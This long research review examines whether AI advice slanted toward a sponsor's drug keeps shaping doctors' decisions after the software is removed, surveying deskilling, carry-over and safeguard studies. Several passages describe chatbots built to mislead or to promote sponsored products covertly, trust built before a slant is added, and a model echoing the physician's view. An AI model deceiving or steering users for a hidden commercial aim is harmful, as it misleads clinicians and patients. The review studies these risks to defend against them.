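One test is to look at how the doctor prescribes in new types of case. If she believes the newer drug suits weak kidneys, that belief should lead her to prescribe it to patients with weak kidneys even in a different clinic where she writes prescriptions on paper, but it should not affect what she prescribes to patients with healthy kidneys. If she has instead formed a habit of choosing the first drug on the order screen, and the newer drug is listed first, the habit should affect her prescriptions for both kinds of patient on that screen and for neither on paper. The test is imperfect because habits can spread to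 similar situations, and a doctor may hold a vaguer belief that the drug is "better".

Another approach is to ask for probabilities as well as decisions. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, did this with 227 radiologists reading chest X-rays, some with an AI's predictions and some without. For each possible disease, the radiologists used a slider to show how likely it was, and then stated separately whether the patient needed treatment or follow-up. In the model behind the experiment, a radiologist recommends follow-up when:

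p / (1 − p) > cost of a false alarm / cost of a missed disease

Let p be a doctor's estimate of the probability that a disease is present. If she considers a false alarm a quarter as bad as a missed disease, she should order a scan when p exceeds 20%. Suppose advice raises her estimate from 15% to 30%, and she now orders the scan. Her decision changed because her belief about the patient changed. If her estimate stays at 15% and she orders the scan anyway, a change in belief doesn't explain the decision. She may be following a habit, or the advice may have made her more afraid of missing a disease.

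A sponsor's software might increase prescriptions without changing any doctor's estimate of a patient's risk, for example by repeatedly reminding doctors of lawsuits over missed strokes. A study would need to record both prescriptions and estimates of risk to identify this influence, because estimates alone would not reveal it and prescriptions alone would not show whether doctors' beliefs about the patient had changed.

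Agarwal and colleagues also had to stop earlier advice from affecting later answers. Some radiologists read each patient's X-ray four times, in sessions at least two weeks apart, with different information each time. Their estimates moved towards the AI's prediction when it was on the screen, but not when they had seen it only in an earlier session, so the break seems to have worked. But this shows only that the prediction for one patient stopped having an effect, and a general belief about a drug may last much longer than the memory of an X-ray.

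Other trials rely on such breaks without checking them. In a crossover trial, each participant works under both conditions in turn, and Wang and Baiocchi found 65 such trials. *Disentangling Causal Mechanisms in Conjoint Experiments Using Mediation* (2026) discusses using crossover designs to separate direct from indirect effects and notes that they require a strong assumption of no carry-over from one condition to the next. Interviewing people again weeks later can make this assumption more plausible, but it costs more. For slanted medical advice, however, carry-over is part of what researchers want to measure, so they cannot use a design that assumes there is none.

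### Why mediation analysis needs more than a randomised trial

Researchers often use mediation analysis to estimate how much of an effect passes through an intermediate step, called the mediator. Here the mediator would be the doctor's belief that the newer drug is better for weak kidneys. Suppose researchers extend the worked example by asking every doctor who gets no advice on the twentieth case whether they hold this belief. The invented results below are per 100 doctors.

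| | Never had the advice | Had it for 19 cases, but not today |
|---|---|---|
| Hold the belief and choose the drug | 13 | 19 |
| Hold the belief and choose something else | 17 | 26 |
| Do not hold it and choose the drug | 7 | 9 |
| Do not hold it and choose something else | 63 | 46 |

Earlier advice raised the share of believers from 30% to 45%. Believers chose the drug more often than non-believers, by 33 percentage points in one group and 26 in the other. Multiplying the 15-point rise in belief by these differences gives 4 to 5 points, so a simple mediation analysis would attribute roughly half of the 8 points that persisted to belief.

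But the researchers randomised only the advice, not the belief, so believers and non-believers may differ in other ways that affect prescribing. For example, doctors who treat many patients with kidney disease may be more likely to hold the belief, and they may also prefer the newer drug because their patients struggle to attend regular blood tests. Some of the difference in prescribing between believers and non-believers would then come from their patients. Prescribing could also change the belief, if a doctor who has prescribed a drug 19 times convinces herself that it must be good.

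The calculation is valid only under an assumption called sequential ignorability, which *Identification, Inference and Sensitivity Analysis for Causal Mediation Effects* (2010) sets out formally. Roughly, the assumption is that the advice is as good as random, which a trial can ensure, and that the belief is also as good as random among doctors with the same history of advice and the same recorded background. Small (2011), in *Mediation Analysis Without Sequential Ignorability*, notes that this assumption is often implausible because the experiment does not randomise the mediator, which here is the belief.

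Collecting more data about the doctors does not always make it possible to separate the two effects. Nineteen good experiences may have made a doctor trust the chatbot, and that trust may affect both her belief about the drug and her willingness to prescribe it. *Semiparametric theory for causal mediation analysis* (2012) cites a proof that when advice affects a common cause of belief and prescribing, such as trust, researchers cannot separate direct from indirect effects without further assumptions, even if they measure the common cause perfectly. It recommends a sensitivity analysis, which calculates how much the estimate would change if an assumption needed to separate the effects failed to various degrees.

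Kwon and Roth (2024), in *Testing Mechanisms*, ask whether a treatment works entirely through one measured mediator, a more modest question that needs weaker assumptions. Their main version assumes that the treatment is randomly assigned and moves the mediator in only one direction. Here, that means the advice may lead doctors to adopt a belief but never to abandon it.

Under these assumptions, anyone who is still a non-believer after the advice would also have been one without it. If earlier advice affected prescribing only through this belief, these doctors would prescribe as they would have without the advice. The number of non-believers who choose the drug could then fall, as some became believers, or stay the same, but it could not rise. In the table it rises from 7 to 9. So unless the rise is due to chance, earlier advice must have led at least 2 in every 100 doctors to choose the drug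 for some reason other than this belief.

A rise in the number is evidence of a direct effect, but if the number had not risen, that would not prove that the advice worked entirely by changing beliefs. The test also depends on asking about the right belief in enough detail. A doctor might go from 10% to 45% sure that the drug is better, still answer "no", and prescribe it more often. The increase would then seem to come from something other than belief, because the question was too crude to detect the change.

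### Randomising a correction

The best solution is to randomise the doctor's belief as well as the advice. *Challenges in Statistics* (2025), a review of causal inference, describes two ways to do this. If researchers can set the mediator (here, the belief) directly, they can randomise it along with the treatment (the advice). Otherwise, they can randomise something that tends to change the mediator. Researchers can't set a doctor's beliefs directly, but they can randomise whether she receives accurate information.

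Suppose researchers study doctors who never had the chatbot and doctors who have just lost access to it. Half of each group, chosen at random, read an independent summary of the evidence on the two blood thinners in patients with weak kidneys. The other half read an unrelated text of the same length. These results are again invented.

| Share choosing the newer drug | After the unrelated text | After the accurate summary |
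|---|---|---|
| Never had the advice | 20% | 19% |
| Had it for 19 cases, but not today | 28% | 21% |
| Difference | 8 points | 2 points |

The correction removed 6 of the 8 percentage points that had persisted. The doctors who never had the chatbot also need to read the summary, because accurate information might change their prescribing too. Without this comparison, the researchers would have attributed the whole fall from 28% to 21% to correcting the chatbot's influence.

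The remaining 2 points are a controlled direct effect if the summary brought everyone to the same belief. *Assumption Smuggling in Intermediate Outcome Tests of Causal Mechanisms* (2024) describes this as the effect of a treatment when the mediator is fixed at a given value. But some doctors will skim the summary or disagree with it, so the 2 points could reflect habit, lost skill or false beliefs that the summary didn't correct.

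A change in belief may not explain all of the 6 points either. A summary that warns doctors about bleeding may also make them slow down, or reveal that the researchers disapprove of the newer drug. A third group could read a general reminder to think carefully, with no facts about either drug. If their rate barely changed, that would be further evidence that the facts caused the difference.

### How asking about beliefs can distort them

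Most of these methods require researchers to ask doctors what they think, and being asked can change what they decide. Suppose researchers ask a doctor how often the newer drug causes serious bleeding in patients with weak kidneys. The question may make her think about bleeding when she otherwise wouldn't have, and she may then choose warfarin for the next patient. The withdrawal test would then find less carry-over than would occur in an ordinary clinic. Guo and colleagues found a similar problem in experiments on single decisions, where having to write down a first answer changed how people used the advice.

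Asking doctors about their beliefs after the decision avoids this problem, but a doctor who has just prescribed the newer drug may report a high opinion of it to justify her choice. Her stated belief would then be a result of the decision, and a mediation analysis would wrongly treat it as a cause.

Researchers can measure how the question affects doctors' choices by asking it of only a random half of each group. If formerly exposed doctors chose the drug 28% of the time when they were not asked and 24% when they were, the question lowered the rate by 4 percentage points. Researchers could then estimate the size of the carry-over from the doctors who were not asked and investigate its cause using those who were.

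Doctors may also guess what the researchers want to hear, and those who know that a study concerns slanted software have a reason to sound sceptical. Agarwal and colleagues offered some of their radiologists a $120 bonus, with a better chance of winning it the closer their probabilities were to the truth. They designed the rule so that radiologists maximised their expected payment by giving their honest best estimate. They took the combined opinion of five experienced chest radiologists as the truth. A study of beliefs about a drug could use the results of large trials instead, but payment might also encourage doctors to look up the answer, which would correct the belief that the researchers were trying to measure.

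Even when they are asked no questions, people may behave differently because they know someone is watching. *Protocol for the Effectiveness of an Anesthesiology Control Tower System*, a plan for a trial in operating rooms, anticipates that this will lead clinicians in both groups to follow good practice more closely. Being watched is also part of the intervention, because a remote team monitors the patients and contacts the operating room. If the control group improves as well, the trial will underestimate the intervention's effect.

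*Computer-Based Driving in Dementia Decision Tool With Mail Support* reports a trial in which all the physicians entered the same clinical data about their patients, whether or not they had the decision tool, so the effort of filling in the form could not explain a difference between the groups. A withdrawal test could do the same by asking doctors who never had the chatbot the same questions, at the same times, as those who lost it. This makes the comparison fairer, but the trial will still underestimate how long the chatbot's influence would last in normal use if the questions prompt formerly exposed doctors to reconsider a false belief that the others never held.

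## Does the influence last once the advice is gone?

The most direct test would be to take the software away from doctors who had received slanted advice for months and see whether their decisions stayed slanted, but nobody seems to have done this. Existing studies each cover part of the question: what doctors come to believe about a drug, how well they work without the software, how they treat patients it gave no advice about, and how much they trust it.

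### Beliefs that patients' recoveries did not correct

If a chatbot recommends a drug for one group of patients and it works no better for them than for others, a doctor should eventually learn this from her patients' results. Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) tested whether this happens in *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, which reports two experiments with 223 people from an online panel who said they worked as doctors.

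Each doctor treated 60 fictitious patients for an invented disease. An AI had labelled half of the patients as highly sensitive to a new drug and half as having low sensitivity. The doctor decided whether to give each patient the drug and immediately learned whether the patient recovered. The labels had no bearing on recovery. In the first experiment, 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it. In the second, 70% recovered either way, so the drug was useless. After the last patient, the doctors rated the drug's effectiveness in each group from 0 to 100. The correct rating was the recovery rate with the drug minus the rate without it.

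| | Effective drug | Useless drug |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 105 | 118 |
| "High sensitivity" patients who got the drug | 89% | 78% |
| "Low sensitivity" patients who got the drug | 56% | 37% |
| Rated effectiveness, "high sensitivity" | 69.5 | 67.6 |
| Rated effectiveness, "low sensitivity" | 51.0 | 47.2 |
| Correct rating for both groups | 50 | 0 |

The doctors still thought the drug worked better in the "high sensitivity" group after seeing 60 outcomes that contradicted this. In the first experiment they also rated the AI's reliability at 3.65 out of 5, above the midpoint.

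One likely reason is that the advice affected which evidence doctors saw. In the second experiment, the average doctor gave the useless drug to about 23 of the 30 "high sensitivity" patients and saw about 16 of them recover. That left only six or seven untreated patients, too few to show clearly that patients did just as well without the drug. Doctors who gave the drug more often also rated it more highly. This fits the explanation but does not prove it, because doctors who already believed in the drug would also have given it more often.

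The doctors also saw only limited evidence against the labels. In the first experiment, the average doctor treated about 17 "low sensitivity" patients, of whom about 12 recovered. If the label had been right, only 45% of such patients would have recovered with the drug, and this result would have been about a tenth as likely as it was at the true rate of 70%. A doctor who began 90% sure of the label should therefore have ended about 50% sure. She had good reason to doubt it, but a careful doctor could still have missed the problem, especially as nobody had told her that the AI might be wrong.

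The labels explain the gap of about 20 points between the two groups of patients, but they may not explain why doctors thought the useless drug worked at all. No doctors treated unlabelled patients for comparison, and people often believe a treatment works when most patients would have recovered without it.

The experiments show that wrong advice can give doctors a false belief about a medicine, and that feedback from patients may not remove it. The experiments do not show how long the belief lasts, because the labels stayed on the screen throughout and the doctors gave their ratings at the end of the same session. A real doctor would also know her patients' histories and have guidelines and colleagues to consult.

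### Students who kept making the AI's mistakes

One of the researchers, Matute, had already tested what happens when the AI is taken away, but with people who were not doctors. In *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases* (Vicente and Matute, 2023), participants looked at images of tissue made up of dark and light cells. They decided whether each sample showed an invented disease by judging which colour was more common. Some had help from an AI that was right on 50 of the 60 images and wrong on the other ten, in which the colours were split 40 to 60.

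In the first experiment, with 169 psychology students, participants who had the AI misjudged an average of 2.2 of those ten images, compared with 0.7 for participants without it. In the second, 199 participants with an average age of 26 judged 60 images and then another 25 without any AI. Those who had used the AI kept making its mistakes on the last 25.

In *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, Vicente and Matute (2026) later gave 175 university students the same task. Among the 59 who were told nothing about the AI's accuracy, the error rate on the misleading images was 29% while the AI gave advice and 19% after the researchers said they had disconnected it. No group worked alone throughout, but unassisted students in the first 2023 experiment got about 7% of such images wrong. If that is a fair baseline, the AI raised errors by 22 percentage points while it was on, and 12 of those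 points remained immediately afterwards. Warnings about AI errors seem to reduce this carry-over.

It is less clear whether the mistakes spread to new kinds of image. In 2023, participants also tended to answer in the AI's direction on ambiguous images with equal numbers of dark and light cells. In the 2026 experiment, uninformed students answered in that direction 54% of the time, hardly more than the 50% expected from guessing.

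These results are the clearest evidence that people can repeat a program's errors without seeing its advice, but the second part of the task came straight after the first, so they don't show how long the effect lasts. The students had learned the task only minutes before they used the AI, whereas an experienced radiologist has thousands of earlier cases to weigh against the software's mistakes. But a radiologist seldom has a rule as simple as counting colours, so she may find it harder to notice that her judgement has shifted.

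### Colonoscopy without the AI

The best-known evidence of deskilling comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor called an endoscopist passes a camera through the bowel to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Image-reading software can mark suspicious spots on the live video. One measure of an endoscopist's quality is the share of examinations in which he or she finds at least one adenoma.

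Four Polish centres introduced such software in late 2021 for a trial in which it ran automatically on some days and was off on others. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, compared examinations from the three months before the software arrived with those from the three months afterwards on days when it was off. The 19 endoscopists had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. Their detection rate without AI fell from 28.4% of 795 examinations to 22.4% of 648, a drop of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

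This observational study had no comparison group of endoscopists who never received the software, so anything else that changed that winter could have caused the drop. In January 2022, for example, Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme, which let the centres take more patients from their waiting lists. The number of examinations in the study rose from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second, even though the researchers left out the first 100 at each centre after the software arrived. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted by Science Media Centre Spain (2025), suggested that this increase in workload might explain the result. Busy endoscopists may inspect the bowel more quickly, and Budzyń and colleagues had no data on inspection time.

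The patients changed too. The later group included more men, who have more adenomas, but it was slightly younger, which should lower the detection rate. After adjustment for age, sex and reason for referral, the odds of finding an adenoma were still 31% lower in the second period. But the reason for referral was unknown for over a third of patients, so the adjustment may have missed important differences. The two centres with the highest detection rates at the start also had the largest drops. Budzyń and colleagues note that this could be regression to the mean, the tendency of unusually high results to be followed by more ordinary ones.

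With the software on, the endoscopists' detection rate was 25.3%, lower than the 28.4% they had achieved before they had any software, although the difference was not statistically significant. If they had only come to depend on the software, they should have done at least as well with it as they used to do without it. A change in patients or workload would explain why detection was lower both with and without the software, but so would a general decline in how carefully the endoscopists searched. The comparison therefore does not rule out deskilling.

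If deskilling did occur, trials that compare detection with the software on and off could overstate its benefit. In these centres, detection was 2.9 points higher with the software on, but some of that difference may have arisen because the endoscopists had become worse at working without it.

### A trial that removed the software

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) came closer to a withdrawal test. Thirteen endoscopists at three Norwegian clinics performed 5,013 colonoscopies, first without software, then with it, and then without it again. The researchers counted the examinations that found at least one polyp (a growth in the bowel) of 5 millimetres or more.

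| | Before the software | With the software | After its removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 less experienced endoscopists | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced endoscopists | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The less experienced endoscopists found more while they had the software. After the software was removed, neither group's detection rate differed significantly from its starting rate, so Pedersen and colleagues found no evidence of deskilling or lasting improvement.

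The result is reassuring but does not rule out a fairly large loss. For the experienced endoscopists, the 95% confidence interval includes a fall from 28% to about 23%, nearly as large as the fall in Poland. They also gained nothing from the software while it was on and may have largely ignored it, in which case they had little reason to get worse without it. The less experienced endoscopists did benefit, but by the last phase they had, on average, about 17 months' more practice than in the first. What they learned in that time could have hidden a loss of skill, and the researchers could not check because they had no comparison group that never had the software.

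The Polish and Norwegian results may both be right, because the endoscopists in Poland were still using the software on other days, while those in Norway no longer had it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any deskilling may be temporary. An endoscopist who expects to have the software back tomorrow might search less carefully today without having lost the ability to find adenomas.

The researchers also counted growths of different sizes. The Polish study included adenomas of any size, while a Norwegian measure began at 5 millimetres. In the Polish study, the average number of advanced adenomas, the kind most likely to become cancer, hardly changed, at 0.062 per examination before and 0.063 after. If the endoscopists missed mainly small growths, the Norwegian measure might not have shown it.

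*Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (2025) covers a longer period, from January 2021 to December 2023. One hospital centre installed the software in half its examination rooms, and the researchers compared 4,712 matched patients. Detection in the rooms without software did not decline. Endoscopists who started with high detection rates improved, while the others showed no significant change. Three years of ordinary practice could again have offset some deskilling, but a large and growing loss of skill seems unlikely, at least in that centre.

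### Does a doctor treat her other patients differently?

Advice about one patient could also change how a doctor treats others. A doctor who has prescribed fewer antibiotics to patients who used a chatbot might start prescribing fewer to everyone. Chen, Li and colleagues (*Directional AI Advice*, 2026) looked for this effect in a field experiment with 179 physicians at a public hospital in Sichuan, China. Only patients used the chatbot, and the physicians did not know about the experiment.

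The chatbot attached a caution to 88% of its mentions of antibiotics and 91% of its mentions of traditional Chinese medicine, but recommended diagnostic tests without reservation 94.5% of the time. Chen and colleagues attribute this difference to developers' fear of lawsuits. A developer may be blamed for recommending a harmful drug, while patients and the health system pay for an unnecessary test.

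The researchers randomly assigned 117 physicians to a group in which they offered the chatbot to half the patients before their visit, and did not offer it to patients of the other 62 physicians. Over about a month, the first group had 11,666 visits and the second had 6,010. Among patients of the same physician, being offered the chatbot lowered the chance of a prescription by 4.6 percentage points, from about 87%, and raised the chance of a test by 2.7 points, from about 23%.

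To check for carry-over, Chen and colleagues compared how the two groups of physicians treated patients without the chatbot, and found no significant differences in prescribing or testing. The difference in the groups' overall practice also disappeared as soon as the experiment ended, and it did not reappear over at least the next eight weeks.

This null result is weaker evidence than the size of the experiment suggests, because most patients offered the chatbot didn't use it. Only 17% did, accounting for 998 visits, or about 9% of all visits to the 117 physicians. The average physician therefore saw eight or nine patients who had used it, out of about 100 that month. Chen and colleagues estimate that using the chatbot made a prescription 27 percentage points less likely and a test 16 points more likely. For the average physician, that is roughly two fewer prescriptions and one extra test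 over the month. Few doctors would change their general practice after so little experience.

The influence also came through patients. Prescribing and testing changed mainly among physicians who said they valued patients' medical knowledge, and hardly at all among those who thought patients should strictly follow instructions. This suggests that physicians were responding to what individual patients asked for. A doctor can agree not to give one worried patient an antibiotic without changing her mind about antibiotics, then prescribe as before when the next patient raises no objection. But a doctor who reads the advice herself many times a day sees repeated arguments about the medicine and might well come to believe them. Chen and colleagues limit their conclusion to the level of exposure in the experiment.

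The patients showed some sign of a lasting effect. Three to six months after the experiment, those who had been offered the chatbot were still 1.6 percentage points more likely to have a test when they visited. This result was only marginally significant, and the effect on prescriptions had disappeared.

The paid opioid alert in the United States gave doctors much more exposure, since it addressed them directly and ran for almost three years. Li and Zhou found that the gap in long-acting opioid prescribing remained after the alert ended. This may be a lasting effect of the alert, but it doesn't necessarily mean that doctors had changed their beliefs. Patients who start a long-acting opioid often stay on it, so some of the later prescriptions may have been for people who started while the alert was running.

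*Exposure to AI models may improve clinical efficiency and care*, from the Toronto children's hospital SickKids, describes a nurse practitioner named Rickard who treats children with hydronephrosis, a swelling of the kidney caused by trapped urine. She found that she could predict an AI model's output while it was still in a silent trial, in which its output did not inform patients' care. Over three years, the share of these children she sent for invasive nuclear scans fell from 80% to 58%.

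The hospital's researchers call this "induced belief revision" and consider it beneficial in her case. They distinguish between learning from a model's repeated predictions and learning from collecting and labelling its data. Only the first would be carry-over from software advice, and it is hard to tell which one changed Rickard's practice. Her experience suggests that clinicians can absorb a model's way of sorting patients without deciding to, but it is a single case with no comparison.

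### How early success or failure changes trust

Advice can also change how much a doctor trusts the software, which could affect her later decisions even if she has forgotten every specific recommendation.

In the 2026 experiment by Vicente and Matute, trust seemed to grow during a single session. Students who knew nothing about the AI's accuracy followed its wrong advice more often on the second five misleading images than on the first five. When asked afterwards, they estimated its error rate at 22%, fairly close to the true 17%, so they knew roughly how often it was wrong but not on which images.

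Vicente and Matute cite other experiments in which people who saw an AI fail at the start followed it less afterwards, and evidence that a bad first impression can make people too reluctant to use a helpful system. To avoid such an impression, they kept misleading images out of the first ten. In the mammography experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, the first ten suggestions were also all correct. Both experiments therefore measured reliance after a good start, without a comparison group that had a bad one. Anyone who wanted to slant medical advice could likewise offer accurate software first and add the slant once doctors trusted it.

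The order of a program's mistakes can affect whether doctors trust it, even though ten errors in 60 cases give an error rate of 17% whether they come first or last. A doctor who stops using the software after an early error never sees its later successes. Suppose doctors give up on a program if it gets either of their first two cases wrong. A program that is right 90% of the time would lose 19% of them, while one that is right only 60% of the time would keep 36%. Some doctors would then distrust a good tool and others would trust a poor one, only because of luck in their first two cases.

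An error can reduce a doctor's trust only if the doctor finds out about it. The doctors in the experiments by Vinas and colleagues saw every patient's outcome immediately and still thought the AI was fairly reliable. In a clinic, the outcome may come months later or at another hospital. If slanted advice leads a doctor to choose one acceptable drug over another, there may be no visible failure.

Even clear feedback may not stop clinicians from accepting wrong advice. In a pilot study by Choudhury and colleagues, nurses and physicians accepted half of the AI's wrong recommendations, although they learned after each case whether the AI had been right. This figure is an average, so we can't tell from it whether they became more sceptical towards the end.

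Doctors may also respond less to software as they keep using it, even if they trust it as much as before. *Computer-aided colonoscopy alert fatigue and its effect on adenoma detection*, a conference abstract, reports on 1,700 examinations at a Montreal hospital. With the software on, endoscopists found adenomas in 49.9% of their first three examinations of the day and 39.9% of later ones. Without it, the rate stayed at about 40% all day. The researchers interpret the fall as fatigue from repeated alerts. If they are right, reliance on a tool can change enough within hours that a morning measurement may not hold in the afternoon.

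### What has appeared in doctors, and when?

| Possible lasting effect | People studied | When researchers looked | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| False belief about a drug (Vinas and colleagues) | 223 self-declared doctors | End of the same session, with the labels still in use | Ratings differed by about 20 points out of 100 between identical groups |
| Repeating an AI's errors (Vicente and Matute) | Students and other lay people | Immediately after the AI's removal | Errors continued |
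| Worse colonoscopy on days without AI (Budzyń and colleagues) | 19 endoscopists | Within about three months of the AI's arrival | Detection fell by 6 points, for uncertain reasons |
| Worse colonoscopy after the AI's removal (Pedersen and colleagues) | 13 endoscopists | On average, four to six months after the phase with AI | No significant change |
| Different treatment of other patients (Chen and colleagues) | 179 physicians | During one month of light exposure and at least eight weeks afterwards | No change detected |

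The evidence on false beliefs in doctors comes from a single session, and the evidence that people repeat an AI's errors after the AI is removed comes only from lay people. The studies that followed doctors for months measured polyp detection, where beliefs about treatment hardly matter, or influence that reached doctors through a few patients. None of this evidence shows that doctors would keep prescribing a sponsor's drug because a chatbot had once persuaded them it was better. But the null results do not make this unlikely, because none comes from doctors who had been reading slanted advice about a drug.

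It is hard to guess how long such a belief would last. It may grow stronger each time the doctor prescribes the drug and the patient does well, but a colleague or a new guideline might correct it within a week.

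## Which safeguards reduce the harm, and by how much?

A good safeguard would help doctors reject wrong advice without making them reject right advice. Training and experience do not seem to be enough. A 20-hour AI course did not prevent errors in the Pakistani trial, and seniority gave no clear protection against a chatbot instructed to mislead. Researchers have therefore tested changes to what people see on the screen and when they see it. Most of these tests used software that made mistakes but was not designed to steer anyone.

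### A traffic light for each recommendation

*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (2026) reports the most direct test on doctors, run by Qazi, Ali and colleagues, who also ran the Pakistani trial. Seventy-two AI-trained physicians received six vignettes with written recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, which they could consult or ignore. Three of the recommendations contained deliberate, clinically significant errors. A randomly chosen group also saw two cues: ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical tests, as a reminder that it makes mistakes, and an accuracy rating for the particular recommendation, shown with a traffic light.

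According to the trial's registration, three models (Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1) each rated their confidence in the recommendation, and these ratings set the colour of the light. The light was red if their average fell below ChatGPT's usual accuracy, orange if it was higher but short of 100%, and green only if all three ratings were 100%. Suppose the usual accuracy is 90%. Ratings of 95%, 90% and 70% average 85%, so the light is red.

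Doctors who saw the cues scored 7.6 percentage points higher on diagnostic reasoning than those who saw the recommendations alone (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). That is about half of the 14.0-point gap between flawed and error-free advice in the team's earlier trial, although that trial involved different doctors and a different version of ChatGPT.

Everyone in the treatment group saw both cues, so the trial cannot show whether the accuracy figure, the traffic light or the combination helped. This matters because an accuracy figure takes almost no work to display, while the light needs three models to check every recommendation. The abstract also gives only one score for all six cases. If the whole benefit came from the three cases with flawed advice, it was about 15 points on those. But green lights may have encouraged physicians to accept correct advice, or orange lights may have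 led them to reject it.

The light could be less useful in a clinic, where a smaller share of the advice is wrong. Suppose it turns red for 80% of wrong recommendations and 10% of right ones. If half the advice is wrong, as in the trial, 89% of red lights mark an error, compared with only 30% if 5% of the advice is wrong. In the 5% case, a doctor who rejected every recommendation with a red light would discard more than two right ones for each wrong one.

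Other models may also catch planted errors more easily than errors a chatbot makes on its own. GPT-5.1 was rating advice from ChatGPT-5.1, so it might well approve a mistake it would have made itself. The other two models were trained on much of the same medical literature and could have some of the same gaps.

### Warning people that the AI makes mistakes

Vicente and Matute tested several warnings in three experiments on a fictitious diagnosis, in which an AI was always wrong about one kind of tissue image. None of the participants took part as doctors. The first experiment used university students, and the other two recruited people online.

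| Experiment | What participants read about the AI | Errors on the misleading images, AI on | Errors on the same kind of image, AI off |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (175 students) | Nothing about accuracy | 29% | 19% |
| | "80% correct" | 20% | 13% |
| | "20% wrong" | 13% | 7% |
| 2 (198 people) | Nothing about errors | about 30% | about 28% |
| | AI can be biased and make errors | 17% | about 14% |
| 3 (243 people) | Nothing about errors | 35% | 24% |
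| | AI can be biased and make errors | 32% | 15% |
| | The same warning, but no AI at any point | 4% | 6% |

The wording "20% wrong" led to significantly fewer errors than no information, but only in the later part of the assisted phase. The equivalent wording "80% correct" did not significantly reduce errors, though the difference between the two wordings could be due to chance.

The general warning worked in the second experiment but had very little effect in the third while the AI was on. The error rate was 31 percentage points higher for people with the AI and no warning than for people without the AI, and the warning reduced that gap by only 3 points. Vicente and Matute could not explain why the same strategy works in some settings and not in others.

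The warning may have done more to reduce carry-over. In the third experiment, after the AI was turned off, the error rate of unwarned participants was still 18 points higher than that of people who had never used it, while that of warned participants was 9 points higher. Vicente and Matute conclude that the warning helped because only the 18-point difference was statistically significant, but the warned and unwarned groups did not differ significantly from each other. The results were in the same direction in all three experiments, so some benefit seems likely, but its size is uncertain. In the first two experiments, warnings made no significant difference to how people judged new, ambiguous images.

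The warnings do not seem to have made people reject correct advice, though most of the images were so easy that the experiments could hardly have detected such an effect. One kind of image in the third experiment was harder, and people without the AI misjudged 13% of these images. With correct advice, unwarned participants misjudged 3% and warned participants 5%, so the warning made little difference. However, Vicente and Matute cite another experiment in which a warning about bias made people less likely to trust a fair model.

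After a general warning, the doctor still has to find out which recommendation is wrong. She also knows only that the software can make mistakes, not that someone wants her to prescribe a particular drug.

### Deciding before seeing the advice

If a doctor records her own answer first, she has something to compare the advice with. Veterinary radiologists who did this agreed less often with the AI, whether it was right or wrong. For the findings with the clearest correct answers, Fogliato and colleagues reported these accuracy figures:

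| | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Saw the AI's answer immediately | 96% | 62% |
| Decided first | 94% | 66% |

Taken at face value, deciding first raises accuracy by 4 points when the AI is wrong and lowers it by 2 points when the AI is right. It therefore improves overall accuracy only if more than a third of the advice is wrong, and this AI was wrong on about 6% of all findings. The 4-point and 2-point differences are small enough to be due to chance, so the one-third threshold is rough. A hospital might still accept a small loss of accuracy if it feared that someone had slanted the advice.

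In a more recent experiment, radiologists followed wrong advice even when they decided first. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* (2026) describes a study led by Filippo Pesapane, in which six breast radiologists read 200 mammograms. The researchers shifted 30% of the AI's ratings by one category. Radiologists followed the wrong rating in 36.1% of cases when they saw it before their own reading, and abandoned a correct answer for it in 33.9% when they saw it afterwards. If the first figure includes mistakes they would have made anyway, deciding first may have given no protection.

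Heat maps did better in this study, reducing the two rates to 17.8% and 17.2%. This seems to conflict with the experiments in which explanations failed to expose errors. One possible reason is that the researchers changed the AI's rating but not the heat map, so the two would have pointed to different conclusions. The radiologists also saw the heat maps only in the last of three rounds, after reading the same images twice.

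Deciding before seeing the AI's answer adds little time in some settings and a noticeable amount in others. The veterinary radiologists took about 190 seconds per image with either method. *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026) compared the two orders with 70 US physicians and a specially adapted GPT-4. Physicians who decided first took 688 seconds per case, compared with 631 for those who saw the AI's answer first. The difference was not statistically significant, but it rose to 92 seconds and became significant when the researchers excluded six physicians who had not followed the instructions. At 92 extra seconds per patient, a doctor who used the chatbot for 20 patients a day would spend about half an hour more.

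Deciding before seeing the AI's answer may also have reduced the benefit of good advice. Overall scores were similar, at 82% for physicians who decided first and 85% for those who saw the AI's answer first. But on the final diagnosis and next steps, those who decided first scored 8.9 percentage points lower (95% confidence interval 1.1 to 16). The researchers planted no errors in the AI's answers, so the trial could not measure how much deciding first protects physicians from bad advice.

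The order also affected the AI's answers. Physicians who decided first pasted their answers into the chatbot, which had been instructed to analyse the case independently. In a sample of 58 cases, all three of the physician's diagnoses appeared in the chatbot's list 48% of the time when the physician went first and 3% of the time when the chatbot did. Everett and colleagues conclude that the model was anchoring on the physician's view. A doctor who decides first therefore needs to record her answer where the chatbot cannot read it. Otherwise, an ordinary chatbot may repeat her opinion back to her, and one with a hidden aim can target that opinion directly.

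### Disclosing who benefits

Disclosure tells people about the adviser's motive, which a warning about errors leaves out. Its effect seems to depend heavily on the details. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) asked regular e-book readers to choose a book to receive. They had randomly designated a fifth of the catalogue as sponsored, so people choosing at random would pick a sponsored book about 20% of the time. When a chatbot promoted these books without saying so, 61.2% of people chose one. When the books were labelled "Sponsored" and people were told in advance that the chatbot would promote some products, 55.5% did, a decrease that was not statistically significant.

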